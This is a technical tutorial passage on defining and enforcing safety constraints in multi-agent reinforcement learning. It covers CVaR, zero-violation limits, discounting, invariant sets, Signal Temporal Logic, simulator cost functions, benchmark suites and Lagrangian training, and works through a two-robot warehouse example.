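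Many papers use a shorter formula. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first defines CVaR as E[*C* | *C* ≥ *q*(1 − α)], the mean of all episodes at or above the quantile, before giving a version with an integral. The two agree when costs vary smoothly, but not when many episodes have the same cost. Since 99.9% of Yield's episodes cost 0, the quantile *q*(0.99) is 0, and every episode is at or above it. The shorter formula returns the plain mean, 0.005, which is a hundred times too low. Ties at zero are normal in safety work, and averaging exactly the worst fraction α of episodes, here 1%, avoids this error.

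Several agents can each have a CVaR limit. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm for this, Worst-Case Multi-Agent Soft Actor-Critic, in which a critic learns the distribution of costs instead of only their mean.

The main difficulty is that most episodes contain no information about the tail. In a simulated network-defence task, *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) compared ordinary training with training that gave extra weight to the episodes with the lowest return. Catastrophic outcomes occurred in 9% of episodes with the extra weighting and 1.5% with ordinary training. The paper attributes this to training that was too short to produce the variety of episodes CVaR needs. Because the weighting was based on return rather than cost, the result is only indirect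 evidence about CVaR limits on cost, but rare crashes would cause the same shortage of informative episodes.

### Zero violation

The strictest definition requires a margin *h*, negative in unsafe states, to stay at or above zero at every step:

*h*(*s*_t) ≥ 0 for every *t*, with probability 1.

Kushwaha and colleagues mention torque limits on robot arms, where exceeding the limit even once can cause irreversible damage. Only Stay, of the three warehouse policies, meets a requirement that allows no violations, because Yield still leads to contact in one episode in a thousand. For a policy that is both useful and free of violations, the team would need a fourth option, perhaps one in which a robot enters only after the other confirms by radio that it has stopped.

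| Requirement | Race | Yield | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 1 | 0.5, met | 0.005, met | 0, met |
| Expected peak cost at most 0.01 | 0.1, not met | 0.001, met | 0, met |
| Chance of any contact at most 1% | 10%, not met | 0.1%, met | 0%, met |
| Mean cost of the worst 1% at most 1 | 5, not met | 0.5, met | 0, met |
| No contact ever | not met | not met | met |

"Zero violation" and "state constraint" are ambiguous terms, so readers should check how a paper defines them. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "zero constraint violation" for methods whose *expected* cost never exceeds its threshold during learning. A warehouse team that raced throughout training under a budget of 1 would satisfy that definition even though it crashed in every tenth episode. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, a "state constraint" limits the expected number of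 visits to unsafe states, so it is also a budget.

### How discounting weakens a limit

With discounting, a late unsafe step counts for less than an early one. Suppose contact under Race begins at step 30 and lasts five steps. With γ = 0.99, those steps count as

0.99³⁰ + 0.99³¹ + 0.99³² + 0.99³³ + 0.99³⁴ ≈ 3.6

instead of 5. Since contact occurs in a tenth of the episodes, the discounted expected cost is 0.36. Race therefore meets a budget of 0.4, although its real expected cost of 0.5 exceeds it. The same contact from step 5 would count as 4.7 and break the budget. A learner can thus satisfy a discounted limit by crashing later, without crashing any less.

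The simplest remedy is to discount only the reward, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does in its definition of the problem. This is not always possible. In a task without an end, the undiscounted cost can grow without limit. Mestres and colleagues also found that their robots learned better with some discounting, and they worked out its price for a budget that is meant to enforce a chance limit. Over *n* steps, the guaranteed limit δ rises to δκ, where

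κ = (1/*n*) Σ γ^(−k), with *k* running from 0 to *n* − 1.

For 100 steps and γ = 0.99, κ is about 1.7, so a design that aims for 1% guarantees only 1.7%. Dividing the limit by κ at the start restores the 1% guarantee but makes the constraint more conservative.

A zero-violation requirement avoids this problem in theory, because costs are never negative and their discounted sum is zero only if every cost is zero. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a discounted count of unsafe steps as a standard test of whether a state will remain safe. But at γ = 0.99, a crash at step 1,000 adds only about 0.00004 to the count, and a neural network that estimates the count could easily miss it.

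### States from which a collision is unavoidable

An unsafe state can become unavoidable before the agents reach it. Suppose the two robots drive towards each other in the passage, each at 2 m/s, and can brake at 2 m/s² at most, so each needs at least 1 metre to stop. When they are 1.5 metres apart, the margin is still positive because they are not touching, but they can no longer avoid colliding. A simulator that emits a cost only on contact gives no warning in this state. Li and Azizan argue that seeking reward from such states makes no sense and can destabilise training.

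The team should instead stay within a *controlled invariant set*. Every state in this set is safe and has at least one joint action that leads to another state in the set. A team that starts in the set and always picks such an action remains safe forever. In the passage, the set contains the states in which the gap is at least the sum of the two stopping distances, which is 2 metres at these speeds. The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has the same purpose.

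In a real task nobody knows the set in advance. Li and Azizan find one by training a second policy for each agent, a safety policy that ignores the task reward. They score the joint safety policy in each state *s* by

*V*(*s*) = inf γ^(t+1) *h*(*s*_t),

the lowest discounted margin at any time *t* after starting from *s*. *V* is at least zero exactly when the margin never becomes negative. It also satisfies *V*(*s*) = γ min{*h*(*s*), *V*(*s*′)}, where *s*′ is the next state, so an algorithm can compute it by repeated updates without following every path to its end. The search then runs as follows:

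1. Compute *V* for the current safety policies.
2. Put the agents in a random order.
3. Let the first agent choose, in each state, the action that gives the highest value while the other agents keep their current actions.
4. Let each later agent do the same, taking into account the changes already made.
5. Repeat until no agent changes its policy. The states with *V* ≥ 0 form the set.

With six agents and ten actions each, this method compares 60 individual actions in every state instead of a million joint actions. Li and Azizan prove that no update lowers *V* in any state, so the set never shrinks.

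As with the delivery robots at the corridor, agents that change one at a time can miss an improvement that requires both to change, so the search can miss safe states. For example, two robots carrying a rigid load towards a pillar may be able to clear it only if both step left. If their safety policies both go straight ahead, neither policy changes, and the search wrongly counts a collision as unavoidable. Which states it misses depends on the initial policies and the order of updates. Li and Azizan treat all states outside the set found by the search as unsafe. In those states the agents ignore reward and maximise *V*, while inside the set they pursue reward using joint actions that keep them in it. This is cautious and may give up some reward.

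If margins have an upper bound, the formula also gives every state that stays safe forever a *V* of exactly 0, because discounting shrinks distant margins towards zero. *V* therefore separates safe states from doomed ones but doesn't show how safe the safe ones are, and when a neural network estimates *V*, a tiny error can misclassify a state. A common variant adds the term (1 − γ)*h*(*s*), which keeps *V* above zero for clearly safe states. Li and Azizan leave this term out for simplicity and say that their method extends to the variant.

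*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) defines a similar set for budgets, containing the states from which some policy can keep the discounted *future* cost within a given budget. The state with the robots 1.5 metres apart is in this set only if the budget covers the discounted cost of the coming crash. With a budget of zero, the set contains only states from which the team can avoid all further cost.

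### Requirements over time

Some rules depend on the order of events. For example, a robot may enter the passage only after the other has left it. A limit on *h*(*s*) at each step cannot express this rule unless the state records what has already happened. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a formal language for such rules. Its basic statements have the form *g*(*s*) ≥ 0, where *g* is something the simulator can measure. Formulas combine these statements using "and", "not" and operators for time. "Always φ" requires φ to hold at every step of a given interval. "φ until ψ" requires ψ to hold at some step in the interval, and φ to hold up to then.

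STL also gives each trajectory a number, its *robustness* ρ, which is a signed margin for the whole formula. A positive ρ means that the trajectory satisfies the formula and a negative one that it violates it. For the two operators,

- ρ(always φ) is the lowest margin of φ at any step in the interval;
- ρ(φ until ψ) is the highest value, over the steps *t* in the interval, of min{margin of ψ at *t*, lowest margin of φ up to and including *t*}.

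Suppose robot B waits beside its end of the passage while robot A comes through. B should stay at least 0.5 metres from the opening until A is out. In the table, *w* is B's distance from the opening and *e* is how far A has come out, which is negative while A is inside.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* (metres) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| *w* − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
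| *e* (metres) | −3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

For "always *w* ≥ 0.5", the robustness is the lowest number in the second row, −0.4, so B breaks the rule by 40 cm at step 4. For "*w* ≥ 0.5 until *e* ≥ 0", the first three steps give −3, −2 and −1, step 3 gives min{0.2, 0.1} = 0.1, and step 4 gives min{1.2, −0.4} = −0.4. The robustness is the highest of these, 0.1, so B satisfies the rule with 10 cm to spare. It does so because A was already out when B moved forward.

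*SafeDiSTL* uses max{0, −ρ} as the cost of an episode, which for an "always" formula is the peak violation described earlier. Its experiments use only "always" formulas with several conditions joined by "and". The designer still has to decide how to combine episodes, since ρ describes one trajectory and a team produces many. Units also matter when a formula joins a distance in metres with a speed in metres per second, because the minimum is taken over the bare numbers. Measuring the distance in centimetres instead can change which condition determines the result.

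### The dispute over budgets and zero violation

Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, write that real robots "always require zero constraint violation". Li and Azizan explain that a single violation can be catastrophic. Both groups object that the usual algorithms for teams only keep the average violation low. Setting the budget for that average to zero is formally the same as requiring zero violation, but the Lagrange multipliers these algorithms usually rely on then become unstable because they can only rise.

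Experience with budgets supports part of this complaint, because learners tend to use up whatever budget they have. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) trained agents that jointly control a simulated walking robot. Their mean cost was zero after 100,000 interactions, then rose as they used the spare budget to gain more reward. In one version of the task, it exceeded the limit for a while before falling back. The paper describes cost growth within the limit as expected behaviour for a method with multipliers. A designer who sets a budget of 1 as a generous upper limit should therefore expect a cost close to 1 whenever taking risks increases reward.

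The first argument for budgets is that when sensors and motors are noisy, there may be no policy that both finishes the task and never fails. Under a strict requirement, the warehouse robots could then only choose Stay. Wachi and colleagues observe that stricter requirements usually reduce reward. Proofs of zero violation also depend on assumptions that can fail in a crowded scene. For example, the guarantee in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) allows an agent that moves in a plane to be at the limit of at most two constraints at once, so it may not cover a robot closely surrounded by three neighbours.

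The other argument concerns how easily agents can learn from the safety signal. Mestres and colleagues wanted to limit the probability of failure, but they trained on a cumulative cost because learning stalled when they used that probability directly. Their small Crazyflie drone then avoided moving obstacles in a real arena, and their humanoid robot broke its posture limits much less often than one trained on reward alone. Zhang, So and colleagues used a method designed for zero violations, and report that teams of the same type of drone completed two collaborative tasks with no safety failures. The tasks differ too much to compare the results, but evidently either definition can produce drones that operate safely.

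Stricter training does not always reduce reward in practice. On simulated running robots, Li and Azizan's method earned much more reward than two budget-based methods while keeping to the constraints at least as well. This is consistent with Wachi and colleagues, because a stricter limit can never raise the best achievable return, but learned policies often fall well short of that best. The methods also differed in more than their definition of safety, so the definition may not explain the gain. Li and Azizan claim to reduce violations but not to eliminate them, because their proofs cover exact calculations over a finite number of states, while the tested version relies on neural networks.

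Requiring zero violation is reasonable for things the robots control themselves, such as keeping enough distance to brake, provided that the invariant set is large enough for them to finish the task. It is too strict as a general rule, as the example of the car surrounded by traffic on a motorway showed. For contacts that depend on noise, a chance limit is more honest, because the designer uses δ to state openly how often they will accept collisions. The warehouse can use both, with a hard rule on stopping distance and a 1% limit on contact.

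## Writing the cost function in the simulator

The warehouse's two rules, on stopping distance and contact, depend on numbers the simulator must compute at every step. The programmer has to choose a physical quantity, set a threshold on it, and decide what to output and whether the episode continues after a violation. A mistake in this code can make an unsafe team look safe, but it usually leaves traces in the training logs.

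### Choosing what to measure

The cost function should use a quantity that the simulator can compute at every step and that closely tracks the harm. For two round robots, the gap between their outlines works well. This gap is the distance between their centres minus both radii.

Robots with arms or legs have complicated outlines, so programmers often measure the position of a single point on the robot. Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a suite of walking and running tasks that accompanies *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, locates its four-legged "ant" by its torso, although a foot may be much closer to the wall. This is acceptable if the threshold leaves room for the legs. The simplification leaves out more in Safety-Gymnasium's *FreightFrankaCloseDrawer*, where a wheeled robot with an arm must close a drawer. The cost is 1 when the robot's base is inside a fixed rectangle and 0 otherwise,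 so the arm can hit the cabinet without incurring any cost.

A simulator that checks for collisions only once per step can also miss them. Suppose the warehouse robots have a radius of 0.3 metres, drive towards each other at 2 m/s each, and are checked every 0.5 seconds. If their centres are 1 metre apart at one check, they are 1 metre apart again at the next, but have swapped sides. The gap between the robots is 0.4 metres both times, so the cost is 0. A physics engine that models contact would make the robots bounce off each other, but the whole bounce could still happen between two checks.

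Most engines update the physics several times per agent step, so the easiest remedy is to compute the gap at every update and keep the smallest. If even these updates are too far apart, the programmer can calculate the closest approach directly. Let *p* be one robot's position relative to the other at the start of an interval of length Δ, and *u* its relative velocity, assumed constant. The robots are closest at time

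τ = −(*p* · *u*) / (*u* · *u*), limited to the range from 0 to Δ,

when their centres are |*p* + τ*u*| apart. In the example, *p* is 1 metre and *u* is −4 m/s, so τ is 0.25 seconds and the distance is 0.

In the logs, missed collisions show up as robots that swap places or suddenly reverse direction in episodes with no cost. Replaying the same episodes with more frequent collision checks is a more reliable test. If the cost rises, the original simulator was missing collisions.

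### Setting the threshold

A threshold can come from physics, like the braking distance, or from hardware limits. Safety-Gymnasium's tasks with the Shadow Hand, a robotic hand with humanlike fingers, restrict one forefinger joint to between −10° and 10°, half its full range. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Multi-Agent* justifies such limits by saying excessive control often damages real hardware.

The suite's speed limits have a different origin. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* explains that the developers trained each robot for a million steps with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores costs, and set the limit at half the top speed it reached. The limits changed considerably between two versions of the suite:

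| Robot | Limit in version 0 | Limit in version 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2.57 | 2.62 | +2% |
| Half-cheetah | 2.88 | 3.21 | +11% |
| Walker | 1.71 | 2.34 | +37% |
| Hopper | 0.37 | 0.74 | +98% |
| Swimmer | 0.048 | 0.228 | +371% |
| Humanoid | 2.35 | 1.41 | −40% |

A humanoid moving at a speed of 2 is safe in version 0 and unsafe in version 1. Setting the limit from a reference policy is defensible for a benchmark, because it guarantees that speed both earns reward and breaks the constraint. But it is circular as a definition of safety, because a slower, less well-trained reference policy produces a stricter limit, regardless of what speed would damage the robot. The developers also tested thresholds for only eight ways of dividing robots among agents, so anyone who divides a robot differently should check the limit again.

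The logs of an unconstrained team show this kind of threshold. In Ji and colleagues' results, such teams exceeded the speed limit in about 860 to 980 of 1,000 steps on the ant and half-cheetah tasks, which suggests that the threshold lies within the task's normal range of behaviour. Another useful check is to repeat the reference training with a different random seed, because a change in the threshold also changes the measured safety of a fixed policy.

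### A 0/1 cost or a margin

A 0/1 cost is easy to interpret because its total is the number of unsafe steps, but it gives no warning. In the table below, the warehouse robots again approach each other at 2 m/s each, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. Each robot needs 1 metre to brake, so the last row subtracts 2 metres from the gap.

| Step | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
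| Gap (metres) | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0/1 cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gap minus braking distance | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.3 | −1.7 | −2.0 |

The braking margin becomes negative at step 25, when the robots can no longer avoid each other, while the 0/1 cost stays at 0 for another five steps. For robots that approach each other at speeds *v*₁ and *v*₂ and can brake at *b*, the braking margin is

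gap − *v*₁² / (2*b*) − *v*₂² / (2*b*).

In the logs, a 0/1 cost appears as long runs of zeros with short blocks of ones. Two teams with a cost of 0 may look identical even if one keeps a metre of clearance and the other 2 centimetres. The simulator should therefore log the smallest clearance in each episode, even if the learning algorithm uses only the 0/1 cost.

A 0/1 cost also doesn't show how severe a violation is. Ji and colleagues criticise the older Safety Gym for converting every positive cost to 1 by default. A robot that nudges a vase then receives the same cost as one that sends it flying, and hitting several obstacles at once may cost no more than hitting one. Their own suite still uses 0/1 costs for speed and finger joints, though how far an agent exceeds those limits could matter just as much.

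A margin can be converted into a graded cost. Zhang, So and colleagues use max{0, *h*}, where *h* is positive in unsafe states. Here unsafe states have negative margins, so the formula is max{0, −*h*}. Mixing up the two conventions assigns a cost to safe states. The error is easy to recognise because the robots receive a cost on the first step, when they are at opposite ends of the passage, and the cost shrinks as they approach each other.

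Like a 0/1 cost, max{0, −*h*} is zero until a violation occurs. The programmer can add a buffer, for example by using max{0, 0.5 − gap}, but this changes the meaning of the budget. Ten steps at a gap of 0.4 metres add up to a cost of 1, while one step of contact adds only 0.5. A team could therefore stay within budget by replacing many harmless near passes with one collision.

*Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) derives a warning from the ordinary per-step cost. It labels a step as hazardous if the agent's cost exceeds a threshold at that step or within the next *H* steps. With *H* = 5, steps 25 to 30 in the table all get the label. Each agent learns to predict the label from its own observation and sends the others a message when the predicted risk is high. This method needs no formula for braking distance, but the labels depend on actual violations, so positive examples become scarce as the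 team becomes safer.

### Ending the episode after a violation

Ending the episode at a crash is realistic when a wrecked robot cannot continue, but it also reduces the recorded cost. Under Race, contact normally lasts five steps. If the first contact ends the episode, the expected cost falls from 0.5 to 0.1, although the robots drive as before. Constant racing then fits within a budget of 0.2, which it previously exceeded.

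The reward can make this worse. Suppose the only reward is −1 per step until both deliveries are complete. A successful Race then scores −40 and Yield scores −60, but a crash that ends the episode at step 30 scores −30. The agents would score highest by crashing as soon as possible.

The results of Ji and colleagues contain a probable example of a low cost caused by short episodes. Without constraints, a single agent controlling a simulated humanoid had an average cost of 960 and a return of 9,118, while a team controlling the same kind of robot had a cost of 159 and a return of 975. The standard humanoid task gives about 5 points for each step the robot stays upright and ends when it falls, so a return of 975 suggests that the team's robot fell within about 200 steps. If so, it was speeding for most of its short run, despite its lower cost.

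Ant tasks can have the same problem. Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo assigns a cost of 1 when the ant's torso height leaves the range from 0.2 to 1.0, and the standard ant task ends the episode outside that range. If both rules apply, a fall costs 1 in total, while walking too close to a wall for 50 steps costs 50.

To detect this, the designer should plot episode length and cost per step alongside total cost. If total cost and length fall together while cost per step stays high, the team is probably failing sooner rather than behaving more safely. One remedy is to let the simulation continue after contact. If it must stop, the simulator can add the full expected cost of the crash at once, which would be 5 in the warehouse. The designer should also record whether each episode ended because of a crash, a finished task or the time limit. A critic that treats all endings alike may learn that no further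 cost follows a dangerous state at step 100, when the episode stopped there only because it reached the time limit.

### Reporting the cost and making the hazard observable

Safety Gym returns the cost separately from the reward, in a dictionary of extra information. A copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms shows one entry for the total cost and another for the cost of entering hazardous areas. Separate entries help with debugging, because nobody can tell from a total of 12 whether a robot hit a person or scraped a shelf. But software written for ordinary reinforcement learning may discard the dictionary, in which case the logs show zero cost from the first episode. Robots acting at random in a cramped passage should touch occasionally, so if the logged cost starts at zero, the software may be discarding it.

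The agents must also be able to observe what they are supposed to avoid. Ji and colleagues found that one of Safety Gym's simulated distance sensors could not detect low objects. A robot with such a sensor can receive a cost for hitting an object that never appeared in its observations. It can only respond by driving more cautiously everywhere or by remembering where such objects tend to be.

For the warehouse, each robot should observe the other's relative position and velocity whenever a real sensor would detect them. Velocity matters because a robot 2 metres away may be parked or approaching at full speed. The robots need this information as well as the central critic, as the blind corner example showed. If only the critic receives it, a map of collision positions will show crashes clustered in the same blind spot.

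### The two robots in code

The following pseudocode combines these choices. It counts a gap below 1 centimetre as contact, because physics engines may leave a tiny gap or overlap between touching objects.

```
RADIUS = 0.30           # metres
CONTACT_GAP = 0.01      # metres
BRAKING = 2.0           # metres per second squared
UPDATES = 10            # physics updates per agent step

step(action_1, action_2):
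    smallest_gap = infinity
    repeat UPDATES times:
        advance_physics(action_1, action_2)
        gap = distance(centre_1, centre_2) - 2 * RADIUS
        smallest_gap = min(smallest_gap, gap)

    t = t + 1
    contact_margin = smallest_gap - CONTACT_GAP
    cost = 1 if contact_margin < 0 else 0      # once for the team

    v1 = speed of robot 1 towards robot 2, or 0 if moving away
    v2 = speed of robot 2 towards robot 1, or 0 if moving away
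    braking_margin = gap - (v1^2 + v2^2) / (2 * BRAKING)

    finished = both loads delivered
    reward = 100 - t if finished else 0
    out_of_time = (t == 100) and not finished

    observation_1 = own state, relative position and velocity of robot 2
    observation_2 = own state, relative position and velocity of robot 1
    info = {cost, contact_margin, braking_margin}
    return observation_1, observation_2, reward, finished, out_of_time, info
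```

The episode continues after contact, and the reward is the same as in the original example. The braking margin is correct only if both robots brake immediately. If they can react only at the next agent step, the programmer should subtract the distance they cover before then, which is 0.4 metres at these speeds with a 0.1-second step.

Before training, the programmer can test the cost function with scripted actions that lead to a near miss, a glancing contact, and head-on crashes at several speeds. Each should produce the expected cost.

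### What existing suites assign a cost to

Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo has a companion suite, Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, for robot arms. The project page of *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control* adds a third, Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym, for robotic hands. The table shows when each task emits a cost of 1.

| Suite and task | What the agents control | Condition for a cost of 1 |
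|---|---|---|
| Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, ants | Parts of one robot | Torso less than 1.8 m from a wall, or torso height outside 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, half-cheetahs | Parts of one runner or two coupled runners | Torso less than 9 m from a moving bomb |
| Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, lifting and stacking | Joints of one arm | Gripper height within 0.02 m of the obstacle |
| Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, peg in hole | Joints of two arms | Signed distance from peg to hole centre at or below −0.11 m |
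| Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym, handover | Parts of two hands | A finger of the first hand outside its permitted range |
| Safety-Gymnasium, velocity | Parts of one robot | Speed above the limit |
| Safety-Gymnasium, ShadowHand safe joint | One hand each | Forefinger joint 4 outside −10° to 10° |
| Safety-Gymnasium, FreightFranka drawer | Base and arm of one robot | Base between −0.25 and 0.25 on one axis and −0.5 and 0.5 on the other |

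A stricter ShadowHand task also requires forefinger joints 2 and 3 to stay between 22.5° and 67.5°. Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks assign costs for entering hazardous areas, touching pillars, and touching or moving vases. In its circle task, the cost is 1 when the robot's horizontal coordinate goes beyond a fixed limit on either side.

Descriptions of the ant corridors are easy to confuse. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* gives a width of 10 metres for the ordinary ant, 9 metres for the longer "many-agent" ant, and 12 metres for a second many-agent task with folded walls. The project page gives the same widths but describes the 10-metre corridor only as having two walls, while the paper describes those walls as folded at 30 degrees. The width affects the difficulty because the cost zones leave a middle strip of 5.4 metres in a straight 9-metre corridor and 6.4 metres in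 a straight 10-metre one. Anyone who reports a result should therefore name the task, the corridor's shape and the version of the code.

Budgets also vary between tasks. The paper's algorithm, Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation, has budgets ranging from 0.2 for the ant to 30 for the peg-in-hole task, whereas Ji and colleagues use 25 throughout. Saying that two algorithms both "satisfied the constraint" therefore means little if they ran on different suites.

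A paper's text can also differ from its formula. In one passage, Ji and colleagues describe the velocity cost as the speed itself, which would penalise all movement. Their formal definition and the documentation both set the cost to 1 when the speed exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise.

### Harm between separate agents

In many of these tasks, the "agents" are parts of one body. Safety-Gymnasium divides its ant into front and back legs, into two diagonal pairs, or into four agents with one leg each. The agents share a torso, so they also share one cost in tasks that measure the torso's speed or position. These tasks test coordination, because one leg can push the torso towards a wall while the others try to steer away. But no agent can run another over or refuse to give way, so success on these tasks is weak evidence that two warehouse robots will avoid each other.

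In Safety-Gymnasium's *FreightFrankaCloseDrawer(Multi-Agent)*, one agent drives the FreightFranka robot's base and the other moves its arm. The cost depends only on the base's position, so the arm's agent has little or no control over it. In Safety-Gymnasium's *ShadowHandOverSafeJoint(Multi-Agent)*, each agent controls a whole hand, and the hands must throw an object from one to the other. The safety rule covers only the angle of a finger joint, so dropping the object doesn't count as a violation.

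Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of learning methods in *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints*. They argue that constraints on individual agents overlook team-level dangers such as collisions between agents.

In Safety-Gymnasium's *MultiGoal* task, two physically separate robots must each reach goals of their own colour and avoid colliding with each other. However, the task's cost tables list only hazardous areas at level 1, and hazardous areas and vases at level 2. Its list of distance sensors covers goals, hazards and vases, but not the other robot. If the code matches these lists, the robots can collide without incurring a cost, and neither can sense the other directly. A user can check whether collisions incur a cost by driving one robot into the other and reading the cost.

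Recent research still relies on these suites. Patel and Truong tested on the velocity and MultiGoal tasks, and reported that no method reached the MultiGoal budget within its training time. They follow the convention of averaging costs over agents, which can hide one robot's violations when the other is cautious. Zhang, So and colleagues used Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo alongside a simpler particle world. *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has separate moving agents, but its costs come from dangerous regions of the map. A separate rule prevents collisions by making agents wait when another is nearby, so low costs are weak evidence that the agents learned to avoid each other.

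Driving simulators are closer to the junction and motorway examples, because each agent can be a whole car. MetaDrive, for instance, assigns costs for crashes and for leaving the road. Its standard environment ends an episode at a crash, while its safety environment lets the car continue, so total costs from the two are not comparable.

Traffic simulators cover many more vehicles but often simplify collisions. SUMO, a widely used open-source simulator, by default moves a vehicle that has hit another to the next road on its route and does not check for collisions inside junctions. Its default time step is one second, so a car at 20 m/s travels several times its own length in each step. These defaults suit studies of congestion, but a safety researcher should turn on junction checks, shorten the step and log every collision before the simulator moves the vehicle.

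Particle worlds have the opposite strengths. They represent agents as simple shapes on a plane, so the programmer can compute every gap exactly. Ecosyste.ms describes one such world, the Vectorized Multi-Agent Simulator, which includes collisions and distance sensors. It can run tens of thousands of copies of a world in parallel, which helps with rare contacts, like the one episode in a thousand under Yield. Particle worlds leave out wheel slip, swinging loads and protruding arms, but they are better for testing whether two robots can share a passage than a simulated ant, whose legs all belong to the same body.

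## Training with penalties, multipliers and hard limits

The warehouse simulator now outputs a cost at every step, but a learning algorithm that only maximises reward does not use it. How the designer includes the cost in training affects whether the robots learn Race, Yield or Stay, and whether they learn to deliver anything.

### Fixed penalties

With a fixed penalty, the team maximises its return minus *w* times its cost. The weight *w* stays the same throughout training. The three warehouse policies then score as follows:

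| Joint policy | Score | *w* = 10 | *w* = 100 | *w* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 60 − 0.5*w* | 55 | 10 | −4,940 |
| Yield | 40 − 0.005*w* | 39.9 | 39.5 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Race scores highest up to a weight of 20/0.495, or about 40.4. Yield scores highest from there to 8,000, and Stay above that. Yield's range is wide because Yield is a hundred times safer than Race and earns only 20 points less. But the designer doesn't know these figures before training, and doubling every reward would double both ends of the range.

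A weight inside the range can still fail, because the team has to discover Yield first. Suppose untrained robots that try to cross earn an average return of 20 and are in contact for two steps per episode. With a weight of 100, trying to cross scores −180 and standing still scores 0, so the team may stop trying to cross before it learns to take turns. Any weight above 10 makes trying to cross score worse than standing still, but Yield only beats Race above 40. No fixed weight avoids both problems, although a weight that starts low and rises might.

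Engineers met similar problems with single agents. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained with a range of penalty weights in SafeLife, a grid world of growing and dying patterns. In one task, the agent had to fill marked squares with live cells without disrupting the green patterns in its way. The combined score was

75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects.

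Every agent in this task scored below zero, which is worse than doing nothing. The scores depend partly on how heavily the formula counts side effects. But the agents achieved either a moderately high reward or few side effects, and none achieved both.

In a second task, removing patterns, small penalty weights made little difference. Above about 0.35, performance fell quickly and side effects then dropped to almost nothing. No weight gave a good compromise between performance and side effects. In a third task, navigation, larger penalties reduced the damage somewhat, but no agent reliably learned to walk through robust yellow patterns instead of fragile green ones. Tuning the weight would probably not have helped, since the agents had not learned which patterns were fragile.

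The size of the penalty is also hard to choose for teams of agents. Du, Gou and Cai (2025), in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, set the collision penalty for their comparison methods at half the reward for reaching a goal. Raising it further did not make the agents safer and stopped the rewards from converging. Zhang, So and colleagues trained three agents to pass through a corridor too narrow for two to pass side by side and cover three goals on the other side. With a small penalty, the team left one agent behind to reduce its risk of collision, and when the penalty was 25 times as large, the team ignored the goals.

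### Multipliers that adjust during training

A multiplier is a penalty weight that rises while the team is over budget and falls while it is under. To derive the rule, write *J*(π) for the expected return of a joint policy, *C*(π) for its expected cost, *d* for the budget and λ for the multiplier, and define

*L*(π, λ) = *J*(π) − λ(*C*(π) − *d*).

Suppose an opponent chooses λ ≥ 0 to make *L* as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can lower *L* without limit by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves *L* equal to the return. The policy that maximises *L* against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return within the budget.

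Training alternates between the two sides. It improves the policy for the current λ, then moves λ in the direction that lowers *L*:

λ ← max{0, λ + η(*C*(π) − *d*)},

where η is the step size. The table applies this rule to the warehouse with a budget of 0.1 and η = 50, and assumes that the team always switches to the best of its three policies for the current multiplier.

| Update | λ | Best policy | Cost minus budget | New λ |
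|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Race | 0.4 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | Race | 0.4 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | Race | 0.4 | 60 |
| 4 | 60 | Yield | −0.095 | 55.25 |
| 5 | 55.25 | Yield | −0.095 | 50.5 |
| 6 | 50.5 | Yield | −0.095 | 45.75 |
| 7 | 45.75 | Yield | −0.095 | 41 |
| 8 | 41 | Yield | −0.095 | 36.25 |
| 9 | 36.25 | Race | 0.4 | 56.25 |

From then on, the team races for one update and yields for the next four or five. Its average cost approaches the budget, but at any moment its policy is either five times over the budget or far below it. If training stops after update 9, the final policy is Race. A smaller η shrinks the swings in λ, but the team still switches back and forth.

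A neural network changes more gradually, which causes a different problem. Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain that the multiplier lags behind changes in the policy's behaviour. The penalty stays too low while violations build up, then overshoots and makes the policy too cautious. They add a quadratic penalty that responds to a violation at once, before the multiplier has caught up. For a single budget, it replaces λ(*C* − *d*) in the formula for *L* with

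(max{0, λ + ρ(*C* − *d*)}² − λ²) / (2ρ),

and uses ρ as the step size for λ. Suppose the warehouse team can race in any share of episodes and always finds the best share. Starting from λ = 0 with ρ = 200, it first races in 60% of episodes, and λ rises directly to 40.4. At the next update it races in 19%, which exactly meets the budget, and it stays there.

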